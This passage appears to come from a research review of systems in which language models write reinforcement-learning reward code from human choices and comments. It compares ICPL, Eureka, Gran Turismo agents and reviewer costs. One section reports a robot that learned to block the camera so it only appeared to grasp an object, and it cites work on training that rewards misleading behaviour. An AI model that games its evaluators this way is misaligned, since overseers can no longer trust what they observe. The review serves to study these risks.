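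Clark and colleagues argue that language is too coarse for this kind of task. Most people don't know the difference between pacing and trotting and would struggle to describe the step frequency they want. But learning from choices alone is slow, because most randomly chosen gaits look nothing like what the user has in mind.

In a simulated test, a program ranked the candidates, and an expert's settings for five emotions were the targets. The mean squared error was 0.223 for the combined method, 0.455 for rankings of random candidates and 0.821 for the language model alone.

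Five people then each described two behaviours and rated from 1 to 7 how well the results matched their descriptions. This small study is valuable because it compares ranking directly with written feedback.

| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 3.9 |
| Language model, then written feedback | 4.2 |
| Ranking four random candidates | 4.0 |
| Ranking four candidates from the language model | 5.5 |

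Written feedback barely helped, and ranking alone didn't help much either. Ranking was useful only when the language model had already found candidates close to the goal. In the same study, people preferred the combined method to the alternatives 77% of the time. The figure was 76% in an earlier study, in which 11 people rated videos of set emotions.

Five people and ten behaviours are too few to show that ranking videos is generally better than writing criticism. "Playful" and "nervous" walks also suit ranking well, because people recognise them easily but can't say how they differ.

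Ranking has limits even for gaits. Clark and colleagues report that people can find the behaviours hard to tell apart. They also expect the method to need more feedback if the reward has more than five numbers to set.

### Tasks that people can't judge from video

All these methods assume that the better policy looks better on video. The clearest exception is a task that Yu, Tan and colleagues had to leave out of their human trials. Anymal, a four-legged robot, has to follow randomly chosen commands for its forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turning. The video shows how the robot moves but not what the command was, so a viewer can't tell whether a robot drifting slowly to the left is following its command or ignoring it.

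The task description is clear and a program can measure the error exactly, so ambiguity isn't the problem. One did in the simulated experiments, where ICPL performed well. More volunteers wouldn't have helped, since every viewer would have lacked the same information.

Showing the goal in the video is sometimes enough for people to judge a policy. In the ShadowHand task, the target orientation appeared next to the hand. Volunteers couldn't measure the exact error, but a new target appeared after every success, so they could judge the policy by how often the target changed. An arrow showing Anymal's current command would probably help too, although people would still miss small errors in speed.

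Missing information is more dangerous when training can exploit it. OpenAI described a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the picture to make depth easier to judge. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) shows mathematically that when people see only part of what an agent does, training on their choices can favour behaviour they systematically overrate.

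The risk that people will be misled by a policy's behavior is probably smaller in ICPL. OpenAI trained its robot directly on predicted human approval, so training rewarded any behavior that misled people. ICPL trains policies on reward functions written as code, and the person only chooses among six results. But the person can still choose a policy that looks right by accident, and the model will then build on that policy's reward function.

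Having a model that interprets video make the choice, as *CoRe* (2026) and the Gran Turismo system do, saves people time but doesn't add information that the recording lacks. For Anymal, the obvious solution is to let a program measure how well the robot follows its commands and ask people only about what the program can't measure, such as whether the walk looks natural. Yu, Tan and colleagues plan to explore this kind of combination. They also suggest letting people explain their choices in writing, which would give the model their reasons.

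## How much ambiguity human feedback resolves

Feedback improved the trained behaviour in most of these experiments, but some of the gain may have come from code fixes or extra attempts rather than from clarifying what the person meant. An experiment can measure how much ambiguity feedback removes only if it keeps the description the same and varies what people mean by it.

### A direct test

Researchers could give each participant a private intention, or ask participants to write down their own in detail. Everyone would then give the system the same short description, such as "make the ant lie down". The system would train a policy for each person, with whatever questions, comments or choices it normally uses. The researchers would then count how often each policy's final behaviour matched the person's intention.

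The count needs two reference points. Let *m*₀ be the match rate when the system gets only the short description, and *m*₁ the rate when it gets each person's full written intention. *m*₁ will usually be below 100%, because training sometimes fails even when the goal is clear. If the match rate with feedback is *m*, the share of the removable ambiguity that feedback removed is

(*m* − *m*₀) / (*m*₁ − *m*₀)

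In a hypothetical example, 70 of 100 people want the ant on its belly and 30 want it on its back. A system that always trains the ant to lie on its belly matches what 70 of them want. If full descriptions raise this to 95 matches and feedback raises it to 90, feedback has achieved 20 of the 25 possible extra matches and so removed 80% of the ambiguity. All three conditions need the same number of training rounds, or gains from extra attempts would be counted as better understanding.

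The researchers should also compare each policy with the other people's intentions. If feedback resolved ambiguity, each policy should match the intention of the person who gave the feedback better than it matches anyone else's, whereas feedback that only made the ants lie more steadily would make every policy match everyone's intentions a little better.

The usual measures can't show how much ambiguity human feedback resolves. A fitness function represents only one intention, so an experiment that relies on it can't test whether feedback distinguishes between different intentions. Votes by outside viewers, like those on Eureka's running humanoid, measure tastes that most people share.

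### Studies that come close

No published study seems to have tested how much ambiguity human feedback resolves when a system writes reward code. Srivastava and colleagues come closest with ROSETTA, because the person who asked for a change also judged the retrained robot. They point out that a success rate shows only whether the robot met the goal in the reward code, which may not be the person's goal. In a common failure, the system mostly ignored an unusually worded comment and barely edited the old reward. The robot then trained well and scored highly at something the person hadn't asked for.

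However, the study's main measure was whether annotators were more satisfied than with the previous video, so a robot could pass by going from terrible to poor. The annotators also decided what they wanted while watching, so there was no earlier intention to compare the result with. And since they all asked for different things, the study can't show what happens when two people use the same words but mean different things.

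*Masked IRL* uses simulated users, so the researchers know what each one wants. The paper defines five features of a robot arm's movement, such as its distance from the laptop and the tilt of the mug. A user can want more of a feature, want less of it or not care, which gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 possible preferences after excluding the user who cares about none of them. The same instruction, "Stay away", can come from users who want to avoid different things. But simulated users never misjudge a video or change their minds, and the method learns from a demonstration instead of feedback.

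*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) uses a similar design, but with sentences from real people. These people had underlying preferences about airlines, prices and other features, and asked for flights in sentences like "I'd like the JetBlue flight". A person might say this because they like JetBlue or because that flight is cheap. A model infers the person's reward function from such sentences and uses it to choose flights in new situations. This is very close to the proposed test, but limited to booking flights.

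*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings et al., 2025) infers a separate reward for each chatbot user from only 10 of that user's responses. Human evaluators preferred the resulting personalised answers to GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time.

The same design would work for trained robots, but with 30 people, four rounds and one reward function per round, the feedback condition alone would require training 120 policies.

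### The Gran Turismo experiment

The best controlled evidence comes from the racing game Gran Turismo 7. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, at Sony AI and Mila, deliberately chose a vague description: "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". They compared three versions of their system:

- **Human comments, wide search.** In each round, the model writes ten reward functions, a filter keeps five for training, a model that interprets video picks the best agent, and a person comments on it.
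- **Human comments, one reward per round.** The model writes a single reward function and a person comments on the result, much as in Text2Reward.
- **Model comments, wide search.** This is the same as the first version, except that a language model writes the comments.

Each version had ten independent runs of four rounds. The researchers then trained an agent on each run's final reward function for five times as long as in the earlier rounds, and entered it in four-lap races against 19 opponents built into the game. The agent always started last, on the same track and in the same car. An agent counted as valid if its time touching other cars and its time off the course each stayed below a limit. Each limit was the worst figure from five training runs of GT Sophy, Sony's superhuman racing agent, whose reward function experts had refined over a long period.

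| | Human comments, wide search | Human comments, one reward per round | Model comments, wide search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid agents | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Agents with a better average placing than GT Sophy | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Best agent's average distance from the first car | 243 m | 269 m | 320 m |

The best agent from the runs with model comments was about as fast as GT Sophy, whose average distance was 318 m. Most of the other agents from those runs failed on conduct.

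Ten runs are not many, particularly for a method whose results vary so much. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* reports that the average reward function its system generates fails. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if the versions were equally good. In the comparison of 10 with 3, 13 agents are valid and 7 are invalid. The probability that all 7 invalid agents fall in one particular group of ten is C(10,7)/C(20,7) = 120/77,520, or about 0.0015. Counting the same split in the other direction doubles this to 0.003.

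With the same search, the advantage of human comments over the model's comments is very unlikely to be due to chance. The size of the advantage is much less certain, because the 95% confidence intervals for the share of valid agents are wide, at 69% to 100% with human comments and 7% to 65% with the model's.

The other comparisons are weaker. The probability is about 0.07 for 8 against 3. That comparison also changes two things at once because the runs with human comments had less search, though that should have put them at a disadvantage. The probability is about 0.47 for 10 against 8, so the experiment doesn't show that wide search improved conduct.

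### What the comments resolved

The model treated avoiding collisions as part of sportsmanship without a person telling it to. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues examined 200 reward functions from the runs with human comments and wide search. All of them had a term for avoiding collisions and a term for staying on the track, including the first-round functions, which the model wrote before anyone had commented.

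The description didn't specify how much contact is too much, or how much speed an agent should give up to avoid it. In reward code, the weights determine both. The researchers found that they could make almost any of the generated functions agree closely with a successful one just by changing the weights of its existing terms. Reweighting wasn't always enough to fix the behaviour, though. An agent retrained on one reweighted function finished higher but had more collisions.

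If the comments mostly corrected this balance, they resolved an ambiguity that would be hard to settle with a clarifying question, because few people could say in advance how many seconds of contact per race good sportsmanship allows, though many could watch a race and say that there was too much.

All the comments came from one of the authors, however. The ten runs repeat one person's idea of sportsmanship, so they show that this person could steer agents to an acceptable standard fairly reliably, but not that ten people with different standards would each have got the agent they wanted. The author may also have known how the agents would be scored, which an ordinary user wouldn't.

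The two limits are also only a rough measure of sportsmanship. Contact time counts against an agent even when another car runs into it, whereas GT Sophy's reward function was designed to identify who was at fault. A short, violent crash adds less contact time than a long, gentle scrape, and blocking a faster car adds none. The researchers kept only the middle half of each agent's 100 races, ranked by performance, which could hide rare but serious incidents. They note that human judges usually assess the conduct of agents meant for release.

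### Whether a model can replace the person

The same researchers tested whether a model chooses between agents as people do. Ten people who knew the game compared pairs of agents from the same round of the main experiment, and at least two people judged each pair. The people saw only videos, while the model was given videos, numerical driving data or both.

| Judge | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
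| Another person | 78.5% |
| Model with video and driving data | 74.1% |
| Model with driving data only | 71.5% |
| Model with video only | 63.0% |

With both kinds of input, the model closed about 85% of the gap between guessing, which would give 50%, and the level at which people agree with each other. With video alone, it closed less than half of that gap.

People given the same description still disagreed on about one pair in five. They may have had different ideas of sportsmanship, or many of the pairs may have been close. If everyone had the same standard but misjudged 12% of pairs at random, they would also agree about 79% of the time. Showing people the same pair twice would help to separate these explanations, since someone with a firm but unusual standard would agree with themselves more often than with others.

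The model chose almost as well as a person, but its comments left seven agents out of ten over the limits. This is partly because its prompt asked for an objective summary of the agent's behaviour and told it not to judge whether the behaviour was good or bad. A person could write that the car hits others far too often, but the model could only report that contact had occurred. The model that revised the reward then received the summary labelled as ground truth feedback.

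The model also summarized at most the first three minutes of a drive that lasted 10 to 30 minutes. So the result of 3 in 10 is evidence against neutral summaries of part of a race, but much weaker evidence against criticism by a model.

There are still reasons to expect choosing to be easier than criticising. A judge who chooses only has to know which of two agents drives more cleanly, while a judge who criticises needs an absolute standard, which the phrase "good sportsmanship" leaves undefined. If all five agents in a round drive badly, even a perfect judge will pick one of them, and the choice won't show that the winner isn't good enough. Mistakes also matter less in choosing, because each agent takes part in four comparisons and one wrong answer may not change the winner, whereas a mistaken comment is used directly in writing the next reward.

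A newer system gets better results from a model's criticism. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 splits an instruction into subtasks, watches videos of the trained robot, and scores each subtask from 0 to 1 with an explanation. It then summarises the recurring failures and revises the subtasks and the reward code. On four tasks with a simulated humanoid, the humanoid's behaviour followed the instructions more closely than it did with Eureka, with a similar success rate. In a package delivery task, Eureka's robot threw the package, while the new system's robot pushed it gently as instructed.

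Those instructions contained little ambiguity, though. The package instruction was to walk towards the package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to the target. Lee and colleagues wrote the humanoid instructions to capture what they wanted, and another model, GPT-4.1, judged how well the robots followed them. The experiment shows that a model can notice when a robot departs from a stated wish, but not that it can find out about an unstated one.

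Sadikoglu and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in ROOT. They define a behavioural gap, the average discrepancy between a policy's rollouts and the behaviour the user intended, and aim to make it small. But the search never measures this gap, because nobody has written down the user's criterion.

People can also combine choosing with criticism, as they do with REvolve's tick boxes. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) lets people attach an optional written reason to each choice, such as "because it avoids collisions", but the method trains a reward model instead of writing code.

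### Standards that change on seeing results

The proposed test assumes that people know what they want before they see anything. If they don't, even a perfect set of clarifying questions would leave some ambiguity, because people haven't formed the answers yet.

The best evidence for this comes from people judging text. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) asked nine professionals with experience of language models to write automatic checks for a model's output. The model had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from a tweet and describe each one. The participants used EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, generates several possible checks for each and selects those that best match the user's grading of outputs as good or bad.

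Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they graded. They added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing ones. Two participants, for example, at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they decided it was enough if most of the items were proper nouns. If someone had asked them at the start whether all or most of the items had to be proper nouns, they would presumably have said all, then changed their answer a few minutes later.

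Shankar and colleagues conclude that people can't completely determine their criteria before judging outputs, because they need criteria to grade but also need to grade to work out their criteria. They call this criteria drift. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

The study also includes a very small version of the proposed test. All the participants had a criterion that ruled out hashtags. If a tweet contained #Nike, one participant wanted the model to leave Nike out, while another wanted it to list Nike without the symbol. Both got the same check, which looked for the hashtag character and suited only the second participant. Grading more outputs didn't help the first participant, because all the candidate checks were based on the same misreading. A clarifying question at the start might not have helped either, because this participant worked out what they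 wanted only after grading several outputs.

Participants had at most 40 minutes, and only three went back to revise their criteria in another full cycle, so the criteria might have settled with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt this, because participants changed their criteria in response to what the model produced, and a different model would produce something else. They compare the process to a court, where new cases keep forcing judges to refine a standard. But the study covered only nine developers, most of whom worked on one small task, so it is better evidence that standards shift than of how often or for how long they do.

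Showing people examples before asking them anything should help, and it would take little extra work if the system already had videos of similar robots. Two of the nine participants graded some outputs before choosing criteria. Both found this very useful, but one of them was among the five whose criteria later changed.

There seems to be no similar study of people who watch trained robots, but their criteria probably change in the same way. The person who corrected Eureka's humanoid probably had no view on hopping until the robot hopped. Discovering a preference this way benefits the person, whereas the change from "all" to "most" looks more like lowering a standard to fit what the model could do. A user who wanted smooth movement might likewise accept a jittery robot after watching three worse ones.

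The proposed test should therefore record people's intentions before and after they see results, and report how well the final behaviour matches each. If it matches only the later intentions well, the researchers would have to find out whether people had learned something about what they wanted or had given up on getting it.

People can also give feedback that no longer matches their standards. One participant in the EvalGen study twice gave an output a bad grade without believing it was bad, to be consistent with earlier grades. Someone who has spent three rounds asking for a particular gait might likewise keep asking for it just to be consistent.

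### What one video can settle

A person watching a video of a robot can settle their standards only for the situations it shows. A reward function must give a number for every situation the agent might meet, and one rollout passes through very few of them. In an example from *Masked IRL*, a robot arm follows a curved path past a laptop and a person. The path fits a preference for avoiding the laptop, for staying close to the person, for both, or just for curved paths. Approving a video leaves the same uncertainty, because the approval fits any reward function that would have produced the same movement.

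In the Gran Turismo experiment, the agent started every evaluation race in last place. Videos of these races show a lot of overtaking, so a person watching them can give plenty of feedback on how the agent passes other cars, but probably less on how it should behave when it is leading and a faster car tries to pass. The researchers also used only one track and one car, so even a result of ten valid agents out of ten is evidence about sportsmanship only in that setting.

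Written comments can apply to more situations than choices between behaviors. "Don't hit other cars" applies on every track, whereas choosing the cleaner of two drives gives no explicit information about other tracks. But a comment's scope can also be ambiguous. One of ROSETTA's annotators asked whether the task could start further back, and in the next round wrote, "no, get it to the center". The second comment doesn't mention the starting position, but the annotator still wanted the earlier change.

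To handle comments that depend on context, ROSETTA has a model restate each comment in light of earlier ones and what the robot did. When Srivastava and colleagues removed that step, the share of context-dependent comments that left annotators more satisfied fell from 84.6% to 70%. The step helps the system carry a preference from one round to the next, but it can't supply a preference about a situation nobody has seen or mentioned.

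The obvious remedy is to show people more situations, since recording another rollout of a trained policy takes far less computation than training a new one. A system could look for starting positions where its candidate rewards lead to different behaviour, such as being ahead in a race, and ask the person to judge what the agent does from there. The proposed test should also score policies in situations that nobody gave feedback on, just as the flight-booking study tested its inferred rewards on new choices.

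## What the interaction costs in human effort and waiting time

Showing people more situations would help clarify what they want but would also take more of their time. Papers on human feedback usually measure this burden by counting judgements. This doesn't capture how long each judgement takes, how much the person has to know or how long they wait between rounds.

### Four separate costs

The total human time depends on how long each judgement takes as well as how many are needed. Teaching the backflip in OpenAI's experiment took about 900 comparisons in under an hour, or less than 4 seconds each. In REvolve, each comparison uses two videos of 30 to 40 seconds, so its 1,400 comparisons would take 12 to 16 hours if people watched both videos in full side by side, and twice that if they watched them one after the other. A recording in the Gran Turismo system lasts 10 to 30 minutes, so watching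 one and commenting on it can take as long as 150 or more backflip comparisons.

The expertise required determines who can give the feedback and how expensive their time is. Preparation also takes expertise. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that they put effort into naming and commenting the game's variables properly before giving them to the model. That work required knowledge of the variables that the person who later comments on a race doesn't need.

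Waiting happens in both directions. The person waits for training to finish, and then the system waits for the person to come back.

*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists counts, time per query and cognitive load as separate measures of effort. It also describes a trade-off in which yes-or-no ratings are quick, but training needs more of them.

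A simple formula for the total is

*C* = *v*(*s* + *nm*) + *dr*(*t* + *p*)

where

- *n* is the number of judgements, *m* the hours each one takes and *s* the hours of preparation
- *v* is the value of an hour of the person's time, which rises with the expertise required
- *r* is the number of rounds, *t* the training hours per round and *p* the hours from the end of training until the person's answer arrives
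- *d* is the cost of an hour's delay, usually much less than *v* because the person can do something else in the meantime.

In ICPL, the person makes 49 comparisons (*n* = 49). Yu, Tan and colleagues don't give a time per comparison, but at one minute each, the comparisons would take 49 minutes. They describe the wait between rounds as several hours, and report 16.4 hours of training for a whole run on the humanoid, their slowest task. Divided over five rounds, that makes *t*, the training time per round, about 3.3 hours.

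Yet each experiment with a volunteer lasted two to three days. Subtracting the training time leaves 32 to 56 hours, so *p* was roughly 6 to 11 hours per round. Slower computers or video rendering may account for some of that time, but much of it was probably nights and other commitments, since the whole process took less than a day when a program made the choices. If a round ends at midnight and the volunteer doesn't look at the videos until morning, faster training might not save any time.

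### Rounds, tasks and training times

| System | Rounds | What the person does | What they must understand | Training time per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language to Rewards (moonwalk) | 4 instructions | Types the next instruction | The movement they want | None |
| Text2Reward | 2 with feedback, then a final policy | Watches a video and writes two short texts | The video and the learning curve | 0.5 to 10 hours |
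| Eureka with written comments | 5, with 4 comments | Describes what is wrong with the gait | The video and, for one comment, the list of reward terms | About 0.5 hours (estimate) |
| ICPL | 5 | Picks the best and worst of six videos | The task description | About 3.3 hours (humanoid) |
| Gran Turismo | 4 | Watches a race and comments on one agent | Racing rules and sportsmanship | About 2 days |

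The Eureka figure is estimated from ICPL's run on the same humanoid task. That run trained 30 policies in 16.4 hours, or about 33 minutes each if they trained one after another.

Xie and colleagues measured Text2Reward's training times on ordinary rented cloud machines with one graphics processor each, without trying to speed up the simulators. Each training run took about half an hour on one robot-arm benchmark and between half an hour and ten hours on the other, which includes Stack Cube. Two rounds of feedback require two more training runs, which add between 1 and 20 hours. Over those two rounds, the person watches two videos and writes a few sentences.

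### Two days per round in Gran Turismo

The imbalance between effort and waiting is largest in Gran Turismo. A full training run of 1,500 epochs, each with 6,000 training steps, takes about ten days on one high-end graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues cut each round to 300 epochs, or about two days at the same speed. Four rounds take about eight days, and training the final agent takes another ten.

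In those eight days the person writes four short comments. The published procedure collects the last one after the final reward function has been written, so only the first three can influence a reward function. Most of the person's time probably goes to watching the four recordings, which takes between 40 minutes and two hours if they are watched in full.

The eight-day total also depends on training all five policies in a round at the same time, which requires five graphics processors and 60 consoles. With one set of equipment, each round would take ten days and the whole search 40 days.

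A clarifying question that makes one round unnecessary therefore saves about two days. A needless question takes about a minute and some patience. By the formula, ignoring the price of computation, a question is worth asking when

*q* > (*v*/*d*) × (*m*/*t*)

where *q* is the probability that the answer saves a round, and *m* is now the time the question takes. Suppose that the user dislikes questions so much that they would rather wait 100 minutes than spend one minute answering (*v*/*d* = 100). For a one-minute question, the minimum probabilities are as follows.

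| Training time per round | Minimum chance of saving a round |
|---|---|
| 2 days (Gran Turismo) | 3.5% |
| 10 hours (Text2Reward, slowest tasks) | 17% |
| 3.3 hours (ICPL, humanoid) | 51% |
| 30 minutes (Text2Reward, fastest tasks) | Never worthwhile for the waiting time alone |

Even this impatient user should accept a question in Gran Turismo that has a 4% chance of saving a round. No experiment has measured how often clarifying questions save rounds, but 4% is a low threshold. In Eureka's dialogue about the running humanoid, one question about posture might well have saved one or two of the five rounds.

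The balance reverses when training is fast. Saving a half-hour round is worth only 0.3 minutes of this user's attention, so a question is worth asking only if it spares them another video and another comment. In Language to Rewards, which needs no training, the system might as well guess and let the user correct it.

Asking many trivial questions can take more effort than it is worth, even when training is slow. Ten questions take ten minutes to answer. If each has a 1% chance of saving a Gran Turismo round, together they save an expected 4.8 hours or so of waiting, which this user values at 2.9 minutes of attention. People who are tired of questions may also start answering carelessly, and a wrong answer could add a round.

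### Replacing the person and skipping training runs

Several researchers have tried to cut these costs by automating the feedback. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes CARD, which replaces the person with a program that writes feedback for the language model. The program reports training statistics, much as Eureka does, and step-by-step figures from the recorded runs with the highest and lowest total reward.

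CARD also checks each revised reward function before training on it. It sorts recorded runs from earlier training into successes and failures, then calculates the average reward per step that the new function would give each run. It uses averages because totals can be misleading. An episode often ends when the robot succeeds, so failures last longer and can collect more reward. If successful runs outscore failed ones often enough (the threshold was 0.8 in the experiments), CARD trains a policy. Otherwise it skips training and tells the language model which runs the function ranked wrongly.

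On 12 robot-arm tasks, CARD did at least about as well as Text2Reward and Eureka, and it matched or beat expert-written rewards on 10. It used about 14,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per task, compared with Eureka's 663,000. The check can't have saved much training, because it could skip only the run between the first and last versions. CARD made two revisions, always trains on the first draft, and has to train on the last version to produce a policy. A third revision helped on the hardest tasks but made results considerably worse on two others.

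CARD's check depends on a program that distinguishes success from failure, so it can't detect a preference that the measure of success leaves out. For example, it favours a reward that ranks yanking a cabinet open by the edge of its door above gripping the handle and not quite opening it.

Heng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution*, recognise that the user's description and the expert's code for measuring success may conflict. They have a language model reconcile the two before the search begins, or write the success code if there is none. In their example, the user asks for a humanoid to stand up, and the code checks whether its torso is above a certain height, so a humanoid that jumps could pass. A conflict like this is a good reason to ask the user a question. A one-minute question would hardly be noticeable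 next to their search, which trains up to 80 reward functions on eight graphics processors. In their tests, the reconciliation alone improved results only marginally.

Replacing a person with a language model loses less when both would judge from the same numbers, because the person then has no other information to contribute, except perhaps experience. *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (2025) compares a language model with a human expert, each adjusting the weights of a reward for a racing game. Both received the same text summary of speeds and success rates. The model's agent went from 12.4% success to 73.6% after one round of feedback and reached 80.4% by the fifth. The expert's agent started at 0% and also improved quickly, with larger changes in each round.

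In the Gran Turismo experiment, far fewer agents were valid when a model gave the comments than when a person did. Replacing the person saved no training time, because both versions trained the same number of policies for the same length of time. It saved at most about two hours of watching, plus any delay before the person replied. Automating the feedback removes *nm* and *p* from the formula but leaves *t*, which is the larger part here. *R^2E* (2026) describes a newer automatic system and acknowledges that the system, like Eureka, REvolve and RF-Agent, still needs many training runs.

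Checking a reward function against a person's choices instead of success labels could save training runs while keeping the person involved. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) defines a score for this check, the trajectory alignment coefficient. Without ties, the score is (*P* − *Q*)/(*P* + *Q*), where *P* is the number of pairs of behaviours that the reward function and the person rank the same way, and *Q* is the number they rank in opposite ways. It runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

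In one example, a car's reward adds up to 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who crashes one trip in ten averages 4, so the reward ranks this driver above a parked car, whereas most people would rather stay parked. A safe trip, a parked car, a crash and this driver form six pairs, and the reward's ranking matches the person's on the other five, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Calculating the score takes no new training.

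The filter in the Gran Turismo system uses a version of this score, based on a model's choices. The score needed about 100 choices to predict results comfortably better than chance, but each round added only 10, so Ma, Subramanian and colleagues doubt that it helped much. In a small grid world, by contrast, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues found that scores from 12 ranked recordings agreed closely with scores from 1,200. The number of judgements a person would have to make probably depends on how complicated the task is.

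### Studies that measure time and workload

Few papers on reward code report people's time or workload. *ARM-FM* (2025), in which a language model splits a task into stages and assigns rewards for moving between them, gives more detail than most because it lists what people did in each environment. They left all 1,000 generated designs for one set of tasks unchanged, added a missing step in another environment and rescaled some rewards in a third. The list doesn't include how long this work took.

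Long training times are one reason for the gap. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) write in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* that most reward design tools, including those based on language models, need so much training that interactive user studies are impractical. They avoided this by giving people feedback that a computer could calculate instantly. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners adjusted the eight weights of a reward for landing a spacecraft in a simple game, trying to match an expert's choices between videos. After every change, all eleven saw the total reward for each video, and six also saw the alignment score.

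| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 5 | 6 |
| Average number of adjustments | 50 | 44 |
| Landings on the target pad | 20% | 63% |

The participants with the score also reported about 30% less workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about effort, frustration and similar burdens. They made only 12% fewer adjustments, so counting adjustments alone would have missed most of the benefit. If each of the 44 adjustments had required even a half-hour training run, a session would have taken 22 hours.

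The difference in landings is less certain than it looks. The group without the score had a mean of 0.20 and a standard error of 0.20. With five people, that is possible only if one wrote a nearly perfect reward and the other four almost completely failed. The comparison also leaves out the work of the expert, one of the researchers, who had watched 148 pairs of videos to provide the choices.

The 2025 study is one of the few to report time. Another 11 practitioners chose between pairs of finished reward functions, with and without the alignment score. The average time was 661 without the score and 334 with it. The paper gives no unit, but these must be seconds (about 11 minutes and under 6 minutes), since a whole session lasted about 90 minutes. The difference in time wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Workload fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale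 when practitioners had the score. The times don't include collecting the preferences the score is based on.

No language model wrote code in either study, and all the participants knew reinforcement learning, so the figures may not apply to the general users Text2Reward is meant for. Even among the practitioners, 55% did no better than chance at picking the more effective reward function when they had only the code and the expert's ranked videos. Six of the 11 took longer without the score than with it and still made worse choices.

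## Approving reward code without checking it

Spending longer reviewing a reward function doesn't guarantee a better decision, and some reviewers may hardly look at it. Either way, people can later take the approval as evidence that a person checked the reward.

### A test for rubber-stamping

Rubber-stamping a reward means approving it without a check that could have led to its rejection. A reviewer has done this if they would have approved a faulty reward by working in the same way, however long they took and however sincere they were. For example, someone who carefully reads every comment in the code, but none of the code itself, will approve a function whose comments are right and whose code is wrong. The same person might reliably reject a function whose comments describe the wrong goal, so a reviewer can check properly for some kinds of fault while rubber-stamping others.

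Even a reviewer who catches some faults may not change the outcome much. Suppose 20 out of 100 reward functions are faulty and a reviewer catches 30% of the faulty ones. The reviewer rejects those 6 and approves the other 94, of which 14, or about 15%, are faulty. Without review, 20% would be faulty.

In general, let *p* be the share of reward functions that are faulty, *c* the share of faulty ones the reviewer rejects and *f* the share of good ones the reviewer rejects by mistake. The share of approved functions that are faulty is then

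*p*(1 − *c*) / (*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*))

With *p* at 20% and no mistaken rejections, the results are as follows.

| Faulty rewards caught | Approved rewards that are faulty |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 30% | 15% |
| 60% | 9% |
| 79% | 5% |
| 96% | 1% |

If *f* equals *c*, the reviewer is effectively rejecting at random, and the share stays at 20% however many functions they reject. So a reviewer who often rejects reward functions isn't necessarily checking them.

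The approval rate isn't very informative either. The reviewer in the example approves 94% of reward functions, but so would a perfect reviewer if 6% were faulty. To tell these reviewers apart, someone has to know which functions were faulty. None of the experiments with Eureka, Text2Reward, ICPL, REvolve or Gran Turismo reports how often the person giving feedback would have rejected a reward known to be faulty.

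### Approving code and approving a video

Text2Reward's users see no code, so they can only approve a video of a policy. Their approval covers that policy in the situations shown. Approving the reward code would mean judging a rule that applies in every situation and that someone may reuse with another robot or training algorithm.

A video of an agent doing well is weaker evidence about the reward function than it seems, because the training algorithm also affects the result. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) trained agents on a simple task scored by the number of steps an agent spends without being hungry. Over 5,000 episodes, one reward function gave an average score of about 139,000 with the training algorithm DDQN and about 15,000 with A2C. Someone who watched the DDQN agent would have had good reason to approve that agent, but not to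 expect the reward function to work with other algorithms.

People who approve only the code have to predict behaviour from a formula, which is hard. A participant in the 2025 study by Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues wrote that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen". Watching a video can reveal an ugly gait that nobody would have predicted from the code, but reviewers may have to read the code to find a term that does nothing.

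### Faults in Eureka's humanoid reward

Ma and colleagues published every version of the reward code from their dialogue about the running humanoid, together with the code that computes the robot's observations. Comparing the two reveals several faults that the researchers don't mention.

The observation is a list of 108 numbers. The reward code refers to them by position, counting from 0.

| Positions | Contents |
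|---|---|
| 0–11 | Height, velocity and orientation of the body |
| 12–32 | Positions of the 21 joints |
| 33–53 | Velocities of the joints |
| 54–74 | Forces at the joints |
| 75–86 | Readings from the foot sensors |
| 87–107 | The robot's 21 actions |

One term, with the comment "Penalize for jumping (both feet off the ground)", counts how many of the numbers in positions 54 and 55 are exactly zero. Those positions hold the forces at the first two joints. The count would make some sense for foot sensors, which should read zero when a foot is in the air, but a joint force is rarely exactly zero, so the penalty was probably close to zero most of the time.

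The code also sums the count across all the robot copies the simulator runs at once and subtracts the total from every copy's reward. So even with correct positions, a robot with both feet on the ground would have lost as much reward as one in mid-jump.

The reward term for "alternating leg movements" is the absolute difference between positions 12 and 13, the positions of the first two joints. In MuJoCo, another simulator with a similar humanoid, these joints twist and bend the waist, according to Debian's copy of the model file, *humanoid.xml*, and the list of observations in Eureka's own MuJoCo test. The dialogue used the Isaac Gym simulator, which may order the joints differently. But the term would be wrong even if the two joints were the left and right hips, because it rewards a difference at each step rather than a change between steps. A robot that held one leg forward and never switched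 legs would collect the bonus the whole time.

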